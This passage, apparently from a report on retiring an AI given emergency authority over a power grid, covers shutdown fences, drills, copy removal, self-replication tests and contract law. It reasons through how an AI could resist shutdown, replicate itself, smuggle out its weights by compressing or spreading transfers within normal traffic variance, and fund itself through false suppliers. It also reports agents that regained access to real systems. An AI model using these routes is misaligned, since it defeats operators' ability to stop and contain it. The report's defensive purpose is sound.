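Zhu and Wang ran 17 scenarios, and all ended as they had specified beforehand. The most useful ones isolate the fence's effect. In these, a worker process scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. In both tests that used only cancellation, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but the action still went through. It also went through in the single test that retired the epoch without installing a fence. With the fence in place, the action failed in both tests, and it failed again after a restart and when it came from a process with outdated information.

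The researchers also wrote a separate program to check the records of these tests. Its results matched all 17 outcomes, and it rejected all 44 records they had falsified. They had recalculated the hashes after each change, so the program had to detect the changes from events that made no sense, such as a message sent after the ledger closed the list.

These tests check the protocol's logic well, but they are very small. The actions were harmless entries in a local record, and no cloud company, supplier or real agent service took part. The same researchers wrote the protocol, the scenarios and the checker. The general guarantee comes from a mathematical proof, which assumes that the list of systems is complete, every fence works and the providers report truthfully. A single account that the operator's searches missed would break the first assumption, so the protocol can't replace those searches.

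### The order of a shutdown

Once fences are in place, the operator can end the leftover processes in an orderly way. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a "coordinated shutdown" for agents being tested, and much of it also applies here. The shutdown software uses a protected record of everything each agent started or delegated. It cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules, revokes access and removes saved instructions that could restart the work.

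Before it stops the AI, the operator has to find and disable any task that the shutdown would trigger. A program might be set to start a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, the reverse of a heartbeat-bound credential. A defensive AI could have a good reason to set this up, such as making sure a substation switches to manual control if the AI goes down. A trusted replacement must also take over any service that has to continue, such as the traffic filter, before the program running it ends.

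An operator with incomplete records can't tell which tasks came from the AI, so it has to stop more than necessary. It can also easily stop too little when agents share information. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when other agents have already read one agent's faulty output. The controls built into A2A and LangGraph either contained at most a third of the faults or preserved at most 16% of the healthy work.

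Lu also recommends an independent verifier, a program or team that looks for running processes, waiting tasks and remaining access without relying on the shutdown software's report. In an urgent case, the verifier should check after the shutdown so as not to delay it. If the attack is over and the AI is cooperating at hour 72, the grid operator can spend the last few hours of the grant finding signal-triggered tasks and arranging replacements before the shutdown. If the AI begins to resist, however, the operator should stop it immediately and accept that some of those tasks may start.

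### Stand-down drills

An operator can find many of these problems before it gives an AI any emergency powers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* (2026) proposes stand-down drills, in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. The article recommends that organisations, especially those that run critical infrastructure, withhold all system access from an agent until it passes.

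It also argues for testing agents as a team, because testing them one at a time could have missed the cooperation behind the July break-in.

A useful drill for the grid operator would run on a copy of the network and include every kind of leftover work in the table at the start of this section. The AI and its subagents would leave behind items such as a queued message, a job scheduled for two days later, and a reservation at a test supplier. Staff would then withdraw the AI's authority and keep watching until after the last scheduled job was due. They should record how long actions continued to take effect and which providers could not give a clear answer.

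If a fence blocks nothing during a drill, the staff can't tell whether it works, because there may have been nothing to block. They should therefore send some late actions themselves, using the AI's old authority, and send the same actions once with the fence switched off to confirm that they would otherwise have succeeded. Zhu and Wang used the same comparison in their tests.

This also partly addresses the worry that an AI might recognise a drill and behave well until the real emergency. It is hard to establish from a rehearsal whether the AI will obey an order to stop. But staff can test, without the AI's help, whether a substation refuses an action under a retired epoch, and the result doesn't depend on the AI's intentions. The test's reliability does depend on how closely the copy of the network matches the real one, and an AI with administrator rights may change the real network during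 the emergency in ways the drill never covered.

Drills also need to be repeated, because the software changes and because a few successes prove little. By the same calculation as for the planted accounts, a failure rate of up to 14% would still be plausible after 20 successful drills in a row. The operator can run the technical checks automatically every night and the full exercise a few times a year. The full exercise should include handing the traffic filter to its replacement, because control room staff who have never worked without the AI may be reluctant to switch it off at hour 72.

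## Finding and removing copies of the model

Drills can test the grid operator's own systems, but the two copies of its AI at partner utilities run on machines the operator doesn't control. Even if the partners are willing to delete them, the operator first has to decide what counts as a copy. A partner could delete every file of the model and still leave a different model with access.

### What counts as a copy

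A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that its training produced. They normally stay fixed while the model works, so whatever the AI learned during the emergency, including passwords, is in its notes and logs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report on tests of AI models, defines a complete replica as the weights, the application code and the software environment, all working on another machine. That suits a test of whether a model can copy itself, but it is too narrow for a clean-up:

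| What remains | What it shares with the emergency AI | Does it carry a foothold forward? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights with the notes and credentials | Everything | Yes, it can continue the AI's work at once |
| Identical weights alone | Abilities and tendencies | Yes, if it runs on a machine the AI obtained, or if the AI can start it |
| Earlier checkpoint (a version saved during training) | Most abilities, perhaps without later safety training | On the same conditions as identical weights |
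| Fine-tuned descendant (the same model after further training) | Most abilities, with slightly different weights | On the same conditions, but a search for identical files will miss it |
| Distilled descendant (a separate model trained to imitate the first) | Some abilities, but not the weights themselves | On the same conditions, and it may need far fewer chips |
| Different model with the notes and tools | Knowledge of the network, and access to it | Yes |

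The notes and credentials matter more than the weights. If the operator's AI is a commercial product, thousands of other customers may run identical weights without any access to the grid. Conversely, the agents that used OpenAI's stolen signing key on 19 July ran on a different model from the agents that had left the key behind.

The weights still matter because a copy probably shares the original's tendencies. If the emergency AI resisted shutdown, models fine-tuned from it might too. Training can also copy secrets into the weights. If the developer trained a new version on transcripts of the emergency, that version might output a password even after the operator had deleted every note. The operator should therefore replace the credentials before anyone uses the transcripts for training.

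### Why copies are harder to remove than accounts

Unlike an account, a copy of the weights has no issuer that can look it up and shut it down. Copying the weights doesn't necessarily change the original file, so examining the original may not reveal that a copy was made. If a partner deletes its copy, another may remain in a backup or on a second server, and more copies can be made from any that survive.

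*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes agents that treat every machine as disposable and survive by starting new instances, which inherit their keys, policies and memory. Such agents can persist if they start new instances faster than existing instances are shut down.

Suppose each copy starts another every four days on average. If the operator and its partners remove each copy after two days, each starts an average of 0.5 more, and the two original copies lead to about four in total, including themselves. If removal takes eight days, each copy starts an average of two more and the number keeps growing. This is another reason to disconnect a suspected copy before examining it.

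A file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it, which takes chips and electricity. Unexplained GPU-hours may reveal a running copy, but not a stored one, which uses none. If the operator has replaced its credentials and put fences at the substations, a surviving copy has no more access to the substations than any other outsider. But it may still know the network's weak points, and it could act against organisations without such fences.

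The operator can avoid much of this problem by choosing where the AI runs. If the developer hosts the model, the AI should have no access to its own weights, and a "copy" is just another session that the developer can end. However, a hostile AI could then disable the defence by cutting the connection. An operator that needs the model on site could keep the weights on a server that the AI doesn't administer.

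### OpenAI's missed checkpoint

OpenAI's task was easier during its July clean-up because the copies it was looking for were on its own systems. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down the family of research models and locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped training and using the main model and those derived from it, but on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the family.

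That checkpoint handled little traffic, which may be why staff missed it. The company had trained these models itself and could search its own machines, yet it took six more days to find this one. The grid operator would be asking other companies to search for copies they may not know they have.

Stopping the derived models also required a record of which model each one came from. File names or matching weights are poor substitutes for this record. The operator needs the same kind of record for accounts.

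OpenAI kept the weights but isolated the model family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed "available copies" from their original locations and began rekeying them, which presumably means replacing the encryption keys that protect them. Keeping a model lets investigators test why it behaved as it did, but requires protecting it indefinitely. OpenAI doesn't report that the rekeying is complete, and "available" could mean that there were copies it couldn't reach.

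### Detecting a copy by its traffic

Copying a large model over a network takes time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. A connection of 100 megabits a second carries 10^8 bits a second, so sending the model takes:

8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^8 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

The AI could send three one-terabyte copies in 72 hours if it used the whole connection, but somebody would probably notice that the connection was full. On a faster connection of 10 gigabits a second, one copy takes about 13 minutes, so the operator might see the extra terabyte in its daily total only after the transfer had finished.

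Compressing the model makes the transfer harder to detect. If the AI shrank the model to a quarter of its size, the transfer would take under six hours at the slower speed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) notes that weights are generally harder to compress than text, although other researchers are looking for more compressible forms. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) recommends strict upload limits as one of the simplest defences.

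Splitting the transfer spreads it over several meters or days without changing the total. Suppose the operator's outgoing traffic normally varies by 20 gigabytes from day to day. A compressed copy of 250 gigabytes could go unnoticed within that variation if the AI sent it over about two weeks. A 72-hour grant is too short for this, provided the operator closes the AI's outgoing routes when the grant ends. But traffic during an attack is far from normal, because the AI has good reasons to send logs and patches to partners. Matching each large transfer with a known purpose is therefore safer than comparing total traffic with the total for an ordinary week.

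If a partner utility already has a licensed local copy of the same model, the emergency AI needs to send only its notes and credentials, which leaves almost no transfer to detect. Sending ten megabytes would take less than a second. This could easily happen on the grid, since neighbouring utilities may well choose the same supplier.

Limiting outgoing data is more dependable than watching for unusual traffic. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever route they used. The operator would have to set the limit on equipment the AI can't administer, and leave enough capacity for backups and for logs sent to outside storage.

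Even a tight limit doesn't protect small secrets. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that checking a model's answers can limit leaks through those answers but not eliminate them. Some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped their detector. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take hundreds of trillions of tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take fewer than 10,000. Replacing keys is therefore necessary even if the operator is confident that no weights left.

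### Tests of self-replication

The AI may also copy itself without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures this ability with tasks from RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills needed for self-replication. In one task, a model has to buy computing power from a cloud provider.

The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of RepliBench's 20 tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time on those tasks. The best models did well at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and to keep their access.

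These are separate tasks, and a real attempt would have to get through every stage. With four stages and an independent 60% chance of passing each, a model would complete all four only 13% of the time. An AI that can retry would do better. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks.

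Other researchers have tested the whole process in one run. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports success in software containers on a single physical server, where the AI already had access to the target. In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* combined copying with breaking into the target machine, and reports that no earlier study had done so. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested agents under pressure by having them keep a service running while an automated process regularly shut parts of it down.

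The UK AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. It also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) stresses that these were controlled tests.

That judgement covers models released up to October 2025 and may now be too reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly regained access to real systems over a period of days. They showed some of the skills the institute had found weakest, although OpenAI's chronology doesn't list any copying of weights.

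Emergency authority also removes several of the obstacles in these tests. The grid operator's AI has administrator access, a budget and partners who may welcome its help, so it doesn't need to break in, earn money or pass an identity check. The remaining difficulties are getting hold of its own weights and keeping the copy running after hour 72.

Anthropic's safety policy no longer lists autonomous replication among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards. An operator should therefore ask the model's developer for recent test results and not assume that a model with strong safeguards can't replicate.

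### Preventing copies from multiplying authority

A copy made with permission raises another problem. Suppose the emergency grant lets the AI spend $100,000 and the AI divides into two copies. If each inherits the full permission, together they can spend $200,000 even though each stays within its limit. In October 2026, Zhu and Wang published a way to prevent this for agents that change or copy themselves. It treats three things separately:

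- **The body** is the set of files and settings that make up the agent.
- **A generation** is one authorised lifetime of a body, with a new serial number and at most one recorded parent.
- **An allocation** is what that generation may do and spend.

Two agents with identical bodies are therefore different generations, and the second gains no authority by matching the first. A ledger outside the agents' control applies these rules:

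1. **Replacement:** the ledger retires the old generation and activates the new one in a single step. If it did this in two steps, a crash between them could leave both active.
2. **Fork:** the ledger retires the original and divides what remains of its allocation among the copies.
3. **Rollback:** restoring an earlier version creates a new generation, which can receive no more than the current one has left.
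4. **Ancestor cut:** when somebody revokes a generation, its identifier goes on a permanent list. Each descendant's record includes the identifiers of all its ancestors, so the ledger refuses its next action, even if it was offline at the time.

For money, the first three rules ensure that:

amount already spent + amounts all active generations may still spend ≤ original grant

Suppose the AI has spent $30,000 of its $100,000 grant when it forks. Copy A receives $40,000 and copy B receives $30,000. Copy A spends $10,000, and then engineers restore the version of the AI from hour 0. That version had $100,000 to spend, but the restored one gets at most the $30,000 that copy A had left. The $40,000 spent and the $60,000 still available add up to the original grant.

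Zhu and Wang also stop copies from pooling permissions. If one copy is allowed to read passwords and another is allowed to send data to outside companies, together they could leak the passwords. The ledger therefore requires a single generation's allocation to cover the whole action, including where the data came from.

The paper proves that these rules hold under ten assumptions. After an emergency, the two hardest assumptions to meet are probably that every important action passes through the ledger's check and that somebody registers each generation before it becomes active. The prototype made the expected decision in all 64 runs of 32 prepared cases, and it recovered correctly from 16 simulated crashes. These small tests checked the rules' logic and did not involve anything like a hostile AI on a real network.

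An unregistered copy has no allocation, so any system that checks the ledger will refuse it. The ledger can't stop that copy from running elsewhere or using a stolen password on a system that doesn't check the ledger. The method would work on the copies at the partner utilities only if the partners had adopted it too.

The rules could also hamper the defence. The original can't stay active beside its copies, and copies can't merge their allocations later. One copy could run out of money during the attack while the other had plenty left, and a manager would have to authorise more.

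### Proofs of deletion and withheld keys

If the partners agree to delete their copies, the operator can ask for better evidence than their word. Three methods could help:

| Method | What it can prove | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of erasure | One machine had no room for the weights when somebody checked it | The checker knows all of the machine's storage, and no other machine is helping it |
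| Hardware attestation | One machine started with particular software | Nobody has the chip's secret key, and the software does what the checker thinks |
| Encrypted weights with a withheld key | Nobody can read the encrypted copies, wherever they are | Nobody kept the key or an unencrypted copy |

In a proof of erasure, the checker fills the machine's storage with random data and then asks for all of it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns everything had no space left for a terabyte of weights. The test also wipes everything else on the machine, and it can't detect a copy on an unplugged disk.

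A deletion log is weaker evidence because the partner writes it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), which surveys ways of checking that a model has forgotten particular training data, describes the same weakness in a method where the model's owner presents training logs as proof. The owner can swap entries and still pass the check.

With hardware attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the software its machine has started. The operator could use this to confirm that a partner's server now runs an approved program instead of the AI. The statement doesn't cover other machines or show whether the AI copied itself before the restart. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers such hardware features promising but notes that not all servers have them.

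Withholding the decryption key is the only way to disable copies that nobody has found. The operator would distribute the weights in encrypted form, and a separate service would release the key only to approved machines and only until hour 72. Once those machines had then shut down and cleared their memory, the encrypted files would be useless.

Encryption alone may not be enough, because a machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model. An AI with administrator rights on that machine might copy the decrypted version, unless the hardware prevents it. The operator therefore needs attestation as well as encryption, and both have to be in place before the first copy runs. Adding encryption later doesn't help with copies that already exist. Rekeying doesn't help either, because an old copy still opens with its old key.

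Withholding keys works better for the AI's notes. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a system that encrypts each note with a key derived from the keys of everything the AI had in view when it wrote the note. Destroying the key to one message makes every summary based on it unreadable, including copies in forgotten backups. In a test with 71 secrets, an attacker with every stored file and all current keys recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, 67 when each note had a separate key, and none with the new system.

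Ordinary deletion is unreliable partly because memory software makes its own copies. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory program for agents, writes a note's old text into a history table when it deletes the note.

The method also erases many harmless notes. If the operator destroys the keys to a random 1% of messages, a note based on 100 messages has a 0.99^100, or 37%, chance of remaining readable. For a note based on four messages, the chance is 96%. In the main test, destroying the keys to 1% of messages erased 73% of the notes when the AI summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time.

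Destroying the keys to the notes cannot remove information that is in the model's weights, that also appears in an unrelated message, or that somebody has already copied. To keep the notes as evidence, the operator could instead move the keys to offline storage that only the investigators can open.

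## Contracts, purchases and services that others rely on

The partner utilities may agree to delete their copies of the AI, but the grid operator's five suppliers have no reason to give up contracts they signed in good faith. The operator can end the AI's control of a contract within an hour by replacing the login and the contact address, but it still has to pay the supplier. People also now rely on other things the AI left behind, such as the traffic filter and the control room's monitoring, and would suffer if they disappeared. In both situations the operator can cut off the AI first, then work out what happens to the contract or service with the people affected.

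### Authority that outlasts its withdrawal

Agency law covers when the acts of one person (the agent) bind another (the principal), such as when an employee orders goods for a company. The main US rules appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). A restatement is a summary of case law by judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, although it isn't law itself.

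Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) distinguishes actual from apparent authority by whose belief matters. An agent has actual authority if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. An agent has apparent authority if the other party to the deal reasonably believes the agent may act, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

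Section 3.11 of the restatement provides that "termination of actual authority does not by itself end any apparent authority". Apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. Suppose the operator handles its emergency purchases through a human manager:

- In hour 2, the operator writes to its suppliers that the manager may order whatever the defence needs.
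- At hour 72, it withdraws that permission from the manager but doesn't tell the suppliers.
- In hour 75, the manager orders another month of servers. The supplier has no reason to doubt the order, so it probably binds the operator.
- In hour 76, the operator tells every supplier that the permission has ended.
- In hour 77, the manager places another order. The supplier can no longer rely on the letter from hour 2.

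If that first letter had included the end time, the order in hour 75 would probably have failed too. Section 3.11 doesn't require notice, since a supplier might learn from the news that the emergency was over. But the operator can send a notice and later prove that it did.

The restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, and an AI is not a legal person, so section 3.11 doesn't apply neatly to an AI that places the orders itself. The operator would probably be no better off, because statutes on electronic contracts generally treat software as its user's tool, and a supplier could argue that a message from the AI was a message from the operator. Under another section of the restatement, someone who carelessly lets others believe that an actor represents them can be liable to a person who relied on that belief and suffered a loss as a result. So can someone who knows of the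 belief and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it. The operator should therefore notify every known supplier at hour 72 and publish a general notice for any it doesn't know about.

The breadth of the original instruction matters less to suppliers than to the operator's own staff. Actual authority includes acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them, according to Open Casebook's *Agency Law*. By analogy, an instruction to protect the network "and its connections" could well cover renting servers. It is less clear whether it covers the two copies of the AI, because the answer depends on what a reasonable person would have understood in that context. But even if the engineers are right that nobody meant to allow the copies, a partner that reasonably relied on the operator's message may still have a claim.

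A few powers remain in force even after a clear notice. Suppose a cloud company agreed to supply servers on credit, and in return the operator let it collect unpaid bills from a reserve account. The American Law Institute calls this a power given as security. Unless the parties agreed otherwise, the operator can't revoke it, and it normally lasts until the operator pays the debt or the cloud company gives up the power.

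### Contracts that software makes

US law mostly prevents an operator from escaping a lease on the ground that no employee read it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, is in force everywhere in the country except New York. Section 14, as published in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows two programs to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. It also allows a program to form a contract with a person. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

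UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, takes a similar line in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Its main rules would apply to the grid case as follows:

| Article | Rule | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lack of human review alone does not make a contract invalid | The leases stand although nobody read them |
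| 7 | The parties can agree how to attribute a system's actions; otherwise the actions belong to whoever uses the system for that purpose | The AI's purchases count as the operator's |
| 7 | An unexpected result does not prevent attribution | The operator can't disown a lease merely because it surprised the staff |
| 8 (optional) | The other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known the user did not expect it | The operator may escape an extraordinary contract, but not an ordinary one |

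Article 8 would help if the AI had leased 10,000 GPUs for five years, because the provider should have wondered whether a regional electricity company wanted them. It would do little for a three-month lease during an attack. The article also makes early notice more useful, because a provider that knows the AI's powers have ended can't easily claim it thought the operator expected another order.

If a copy at a partner utility rents a server in the second week, under UNCITRAL's guide the rental would be attributed to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. A partner that runs the copy for its own defence may be the user. The answer could be different if the copy was working for the operator at the time, and UNCITRAL does not change agency law.

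Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies several points that US law leaves open. Under the official comments on UETA, the intention behind an automated contract comes from "the programming and use of the machine". This works when the same company programs and uses the machine, but a separate developer may have built an AI to favour a particular shop, against the user's interests. The comments also assume that a tool has no will of its own, which may become harder to maintain as AI systems act more independently.

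In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks an AI for running shoes under $100 and gets a pair costing £250. The user may owe the shop the money and then try to recover it from the AI's developer, whose terms of service probably exclude liability. UETA has rules for some errors, which depend partly on whether the parties had agreed on a way to catch them. For other errors, a court would turn to the general law of mistake and fairness. Likewise, if an AI exceeds a budget that only its operator knows about, the supplier may still be entitled to payment.

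### Ending powers while keeping obligations

Governments usually solve this problem with a savings clause, which preserves certain things that a change in the law would otherwise end. Under the US National Emergencies Act, officials must stop using the powers an emergency gave them when it ends. But this doesn't affect actions already taken, proceedings not yet concluded, later proceedings based on earlier acts, or "any rights or duties that matured" before that date.

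In the grid case, a similar clause would cover an order the AI placed in hour 70 that the supplier hasn't delivered. A factory could claim damages for the power the AI cut in hour 30, and the operator would still have to pay for sensors that arrived in hour 60. The Act is useful only as a model for drafting, because it deals with presidential powers and the operator is a company.

The clause would protect too much if the operator copied it word for word. Creating a service account is also an "action taken", so somebody could argue that all 40 accounts should survive. The operator should write a version that protects what it owes to other people but not the AI's access. For example, the grant could provide that its end "does not affect money owed, goods delivered or claims for damage" but closes every account, key and process created under it, except those a named manager has separately approved.

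When Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, some emergency powers had been in use for decades. OpenJurist's *50 USC 1601* shows that Congress ended those powers two years after 14 September 1976, with the same savings clause. The delay left time to put any power still needed on a permanent legal basis. A company can likewise delay ending services while it arranges a permanent basis for those still needed, though two years would be far too long to leave an AI's passwords working.

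The other idea comes from the rules on frozen foreign property. According to vLex's *50 U.S.C. § 1706 Savings Provisions*, certain controls on property can continue after an emergency if claims involving the foreign country or its nationals make that necessary. The operator could likewise lock a disputed server and keep it intact until a claim over it is settled. Until then, neither the AI nor anyone else could run programs on it.

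### Paying to end war contracts

Savings clauses preserve obligations but don't wind them up. The clearest precedent for winding them up comes from the Second World War, when the US government had to stop buying weapons from thousands of companies that had hired staff and bought materials to make them. The government began organising this during the war. The Contract Settlement Act became law on 1 July 1944, more than a year before Japan surrendered. According to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*, the Act set up an Office of Contract Settlement with an advisory board and an appeal board, and a Joint Contract Termination Board had preceded the office in 1943.

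Justia's *2004 US Code* (2004) lists the Act's aims, which included giving contractors as much warning as possible that their work would end, so that materials, workers and factories could be put to other uses. The Act also aimed to clear unwanted war materials out of the factories quickly, prevent improper payments and detect fraud. The grid operator also needs to detect fraud, because an AI or its copy could set up a false supplier and fund itself through the invoices. Somebody should check that a supplier exists and has made its deliveries before it is paid to settle a contract.

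Under the Act, a contractor whose war contract was ended could claim "fair compensation", which the text on GovInfo calls a "termination claim". Officials were to settle these claims by agreement wherever feasible. Where they couldn't, under the provision on Justia, they were to use methods that took account of manufacturing, selling and administrative costs, among other things.

The law also capped compensation so that a contractor would not earn more from cancellation than from finishing the job. The formula in OpenJurist's *41 USC 106* generally limited compensation to the contract price minus other payments under the contract. If a contractor had already received $600,000 under a $1 million contract, the cap would have been $400,000, apart from some excluded items.

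US government contracts still commonly include a right to "termination for convenience", which lets the government end the contract when it no longer needs the goods, without accusing the supplier of any failure. The government pays for work done and reasonable closing costs, but usually not for the profit the supplier expected on the unfinished work.

A private operator has no such right unless its contract includes one, and it can't ask Congress to create a settlement office. But it will have far fewer contracts to settle and can probably negotiate with five suppliers directly. Disputes may still outlast the emergency by years, since the appeal board's records run to 1953.

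### A lease with 90 days' notice

Suppose the AI leased one of its three clusters for $50,000 a month, with 90 days' notice required to end the lease. If the operator gives notice at hour 72, it will pay about another $150,000. Taking a month to discover the lease would add $50,000, which is a good reason to look for unexplained spending early.

None of that money has to support the AI, because the operator can shut down the machines and cancel every login at hour 72 while still paying for the cluster. But someone who sees three more months of bills might leave the machines running to get some value from them, with the AI's software still installed.

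Better clauses could have made leaving much cheaper:

| Clause in the lease | Cost after hour 72 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice | $150,000 | None for the provider, which is why it may insist on it |
| 7 days' notice once the emergency has ended | About $11,700 | The provider may charge more each month |
| The lease ends after 30 days unless a named manager renews it | $45,000 for the remaining 27 days | The operator loses a useful cluster if nobody renews |
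| The operator can leave at once and pay the provider's proven costs, up to $30,000 | At most $30,000 | The parties may argue about the costs |
| The operator can pass the lease to another customer | $50,000 if somebody takes it over after 30 days | Nobody may want it |

A shorter notice period is often worth a higher rent. Suppose a lease with seven days' notice costs $70,000 a month, and a standard lease with 90 days' notice costs $50,000. If the operator gives notice after three days, it pays about $23,000 in total under the short-notice lease and $155,000 under the standard one. The standard lease is cheaper only if the operator waits more than about 200 days to give notice.

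The operator has to agree on these terms before the crisis, because an AI under attack will probably accept a provider's standard conditions in seconds. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers clauses for a framework agreement, a contract that sets the rules for later purchases. The document is a working draft from May 2026 that the European Law Institute hasn't approved.

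Under the draft, the parties can list which systems may make contracts and for what purposes. The company using a system bears the consequences of its actions, with an optional exception for an "unexpected outcome". In one version, that means any action outside the parameters or purposes set by the contract. The operator could make the grant's end time one of these parameters, so that a purchase after it ends, in hour 75, would be an unexpected outcome. Under another option, the company must object promptly or remain bound.

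The draft has each party guarantee that its system's settings match the agreed parameters. If the operator left the AI able to buy after hour 72, the provider could accept that the purchase was unexpected and still claim damages for the broken guarantee. A copy or subagent may also be missing from the list of permitted systems. One option in the draft makes the company that used an unlisted system responsible for that system's actions and requires it to compensate the other party for any loss. The operator should therefore decide how the contract treats subagents before signing it.

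These terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. If the AI can sign with anyone, it may use a provider with no framework agreement, perhaps because all the others are full. The operator could allow this but limit the exit cost, which is what the operator would pay to leave the contract at hour 72. With a limit of $25,000, the AI could sign a seven-day lease without asking but would need a manager's approval for the 90-day one. As with the AI's budgets and quotas, only a person should be able to raise the limit.

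### Transferring a service to people

The operator can remove a service that people use, transfer it to a human owner and approve it again, or disable it in stages to find out who needs it. Removal is the right choice for the idle subagents and any cluster whose work has ended. It is fast, and nobody has to understand how the AI set the service up. Removal is a bad choice for the traffic filter while the control network depends on it.

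Transfer and fresh approval belong together. If the head of control-room systems merely becomes the named owner of the filter, it will go on following rules that the AI wrote and that no engineer has read. If engineers approve the rules but leave the AI as the account's owner, it can change them again the next day. A complete transfer would go like this:

1. The new owner replaces the credentials, the recovery address and the payment details.
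2. Engineers check where the service gets its instructions and where it sends data.
3. They reduce its permissions to what its users need.
4. Somebody who could have refused approves it under the ordinary rules, with a date for the next review.
5. The supplier confirms in writing who may now give it orders.

The paperwork in step 5 depends on whose name is on the contract. If the AI signed for the operator, the operator is already a party and only the named contact has to change. If it signed through a partner utility, then the operator, the partner and the supplier all have to agree to replace the contract, which lawyers call novation. The supplier can refuse or ask for a higher price.

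Using a service for weeks can also weaken the operator's legal position. If the AI had no authority to sign the contract, the operator may be able to reject it, but knowingly keeping the benefits can count as accepting it. If the contract requires prompt objection, a proper technical review may take too long, since it can last a month. The operator should write to the supplier in the first few days to say that it disputes the contract and is using the service only while it investigates. This won't always preserve the right to reject the contract, but it is safer than saying nothing.

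### Disabling in stages to find dependants

Some people rely on a service without knowing it. A report may take its figures from a database that the AI created in hour 20, and its readers may never have heard of the database. The operator can ask around and read the connection logs, but eventually it has to switch the service off and see what stops.

The operator should shut the service down in steps that an engineer can reverse. First, it gives known users new credentials, cancels the old ones, and records every program that still tries to connect. It then switches the service off for an hour on a day of low demand, then for a day, and then for a week. Whoever restores the service after a complaint must leave the AI's old credentials cancelled, or restoring it will reopen the foothold.

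This method finds frequent users much more reliably than rare ones. Suppose a program uses the database at irregular times, on average once a month. The chance that it doesn't try to connect during an outage of t days is about e^(−t/30). A one-day outage would miss it about 97% of the time and a week-long outage about 79%. Even a 90-day outage would miss it about 5% of the time. On a power grid, a rare use such as restarting the network after a blackout may be the most important one, so engineers also need to check the emergency procedures by hand.

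Services that raise alarms need a separate test. When a monitoring service stops, the control room may see no warnings and assume all is well, so nobody complains. The operator can send a harmless test alarm and check whether it reaches the person on duty.

One advantage of the 90-day lease is that the operator can keep the machines switched off but recoverable for most of the notice period, since it has to pay for the cluster until the notice runs out. If a forgotten user appears in week six, engineers can restore only the function that user relied on, using a machine they trust. If the operator had paid a fee to leave at once, it would need its own copy of the data to restore that function.

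### The ratchet argument

Reviews and staged tests take effort, and after a crisis people may prefer to leave things as they are. The economic historian Robert Higgs made a similar argument about governments in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He described a ratchet, in which a government takes on new powers in a crisis and gives up only some of the new ones afterwards. By then, officials and businesses rely on the new arrangements, courts have accepted them, and the public is used to them.

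Emergency measures in the US have shaped the response to later crises. President Roosevelt used a 1917 law restricting trade with wartime enemies to close the banks during a financial panic in 1933. The War Finance Corporation of the First World War became the model for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation of 1932, which by 1944 was one of the agencies whose war contracts needed settling.

Higgs's critics can point out that governments were also growing for other reasons, such as richer populations and demand for pensions, so a larger government after a war doesn't show that the war caused the growth. Higgs accepted that a crisis alone isn't enough to make a government grow. The US government expanded little during the depression of the 1890s, which he attributed to the political beliefs of the time. Many emergency arrangements also ended, including the Office of Contract Settlement, which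 closed, and the old emergency powers, which lapsed in 1978. Some of what remains may be worth having, and measuring the government's size can't show whether it is.

The argument is probably stronger as a warning about how people behave once they depend on something than as a law of history. The warning applies fairly well to the grid operator. The control room has built its backups on the AI's accounts, the suppliers want their contracts to continue, and whoever proposes closing an account will get the blame if something fails, while nobody gets similar blame for leaving one open. We have no direct evidence yet of how strong these pressures are after an AI has been granted emergency authority.

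### Choosing what happens when nobody decides

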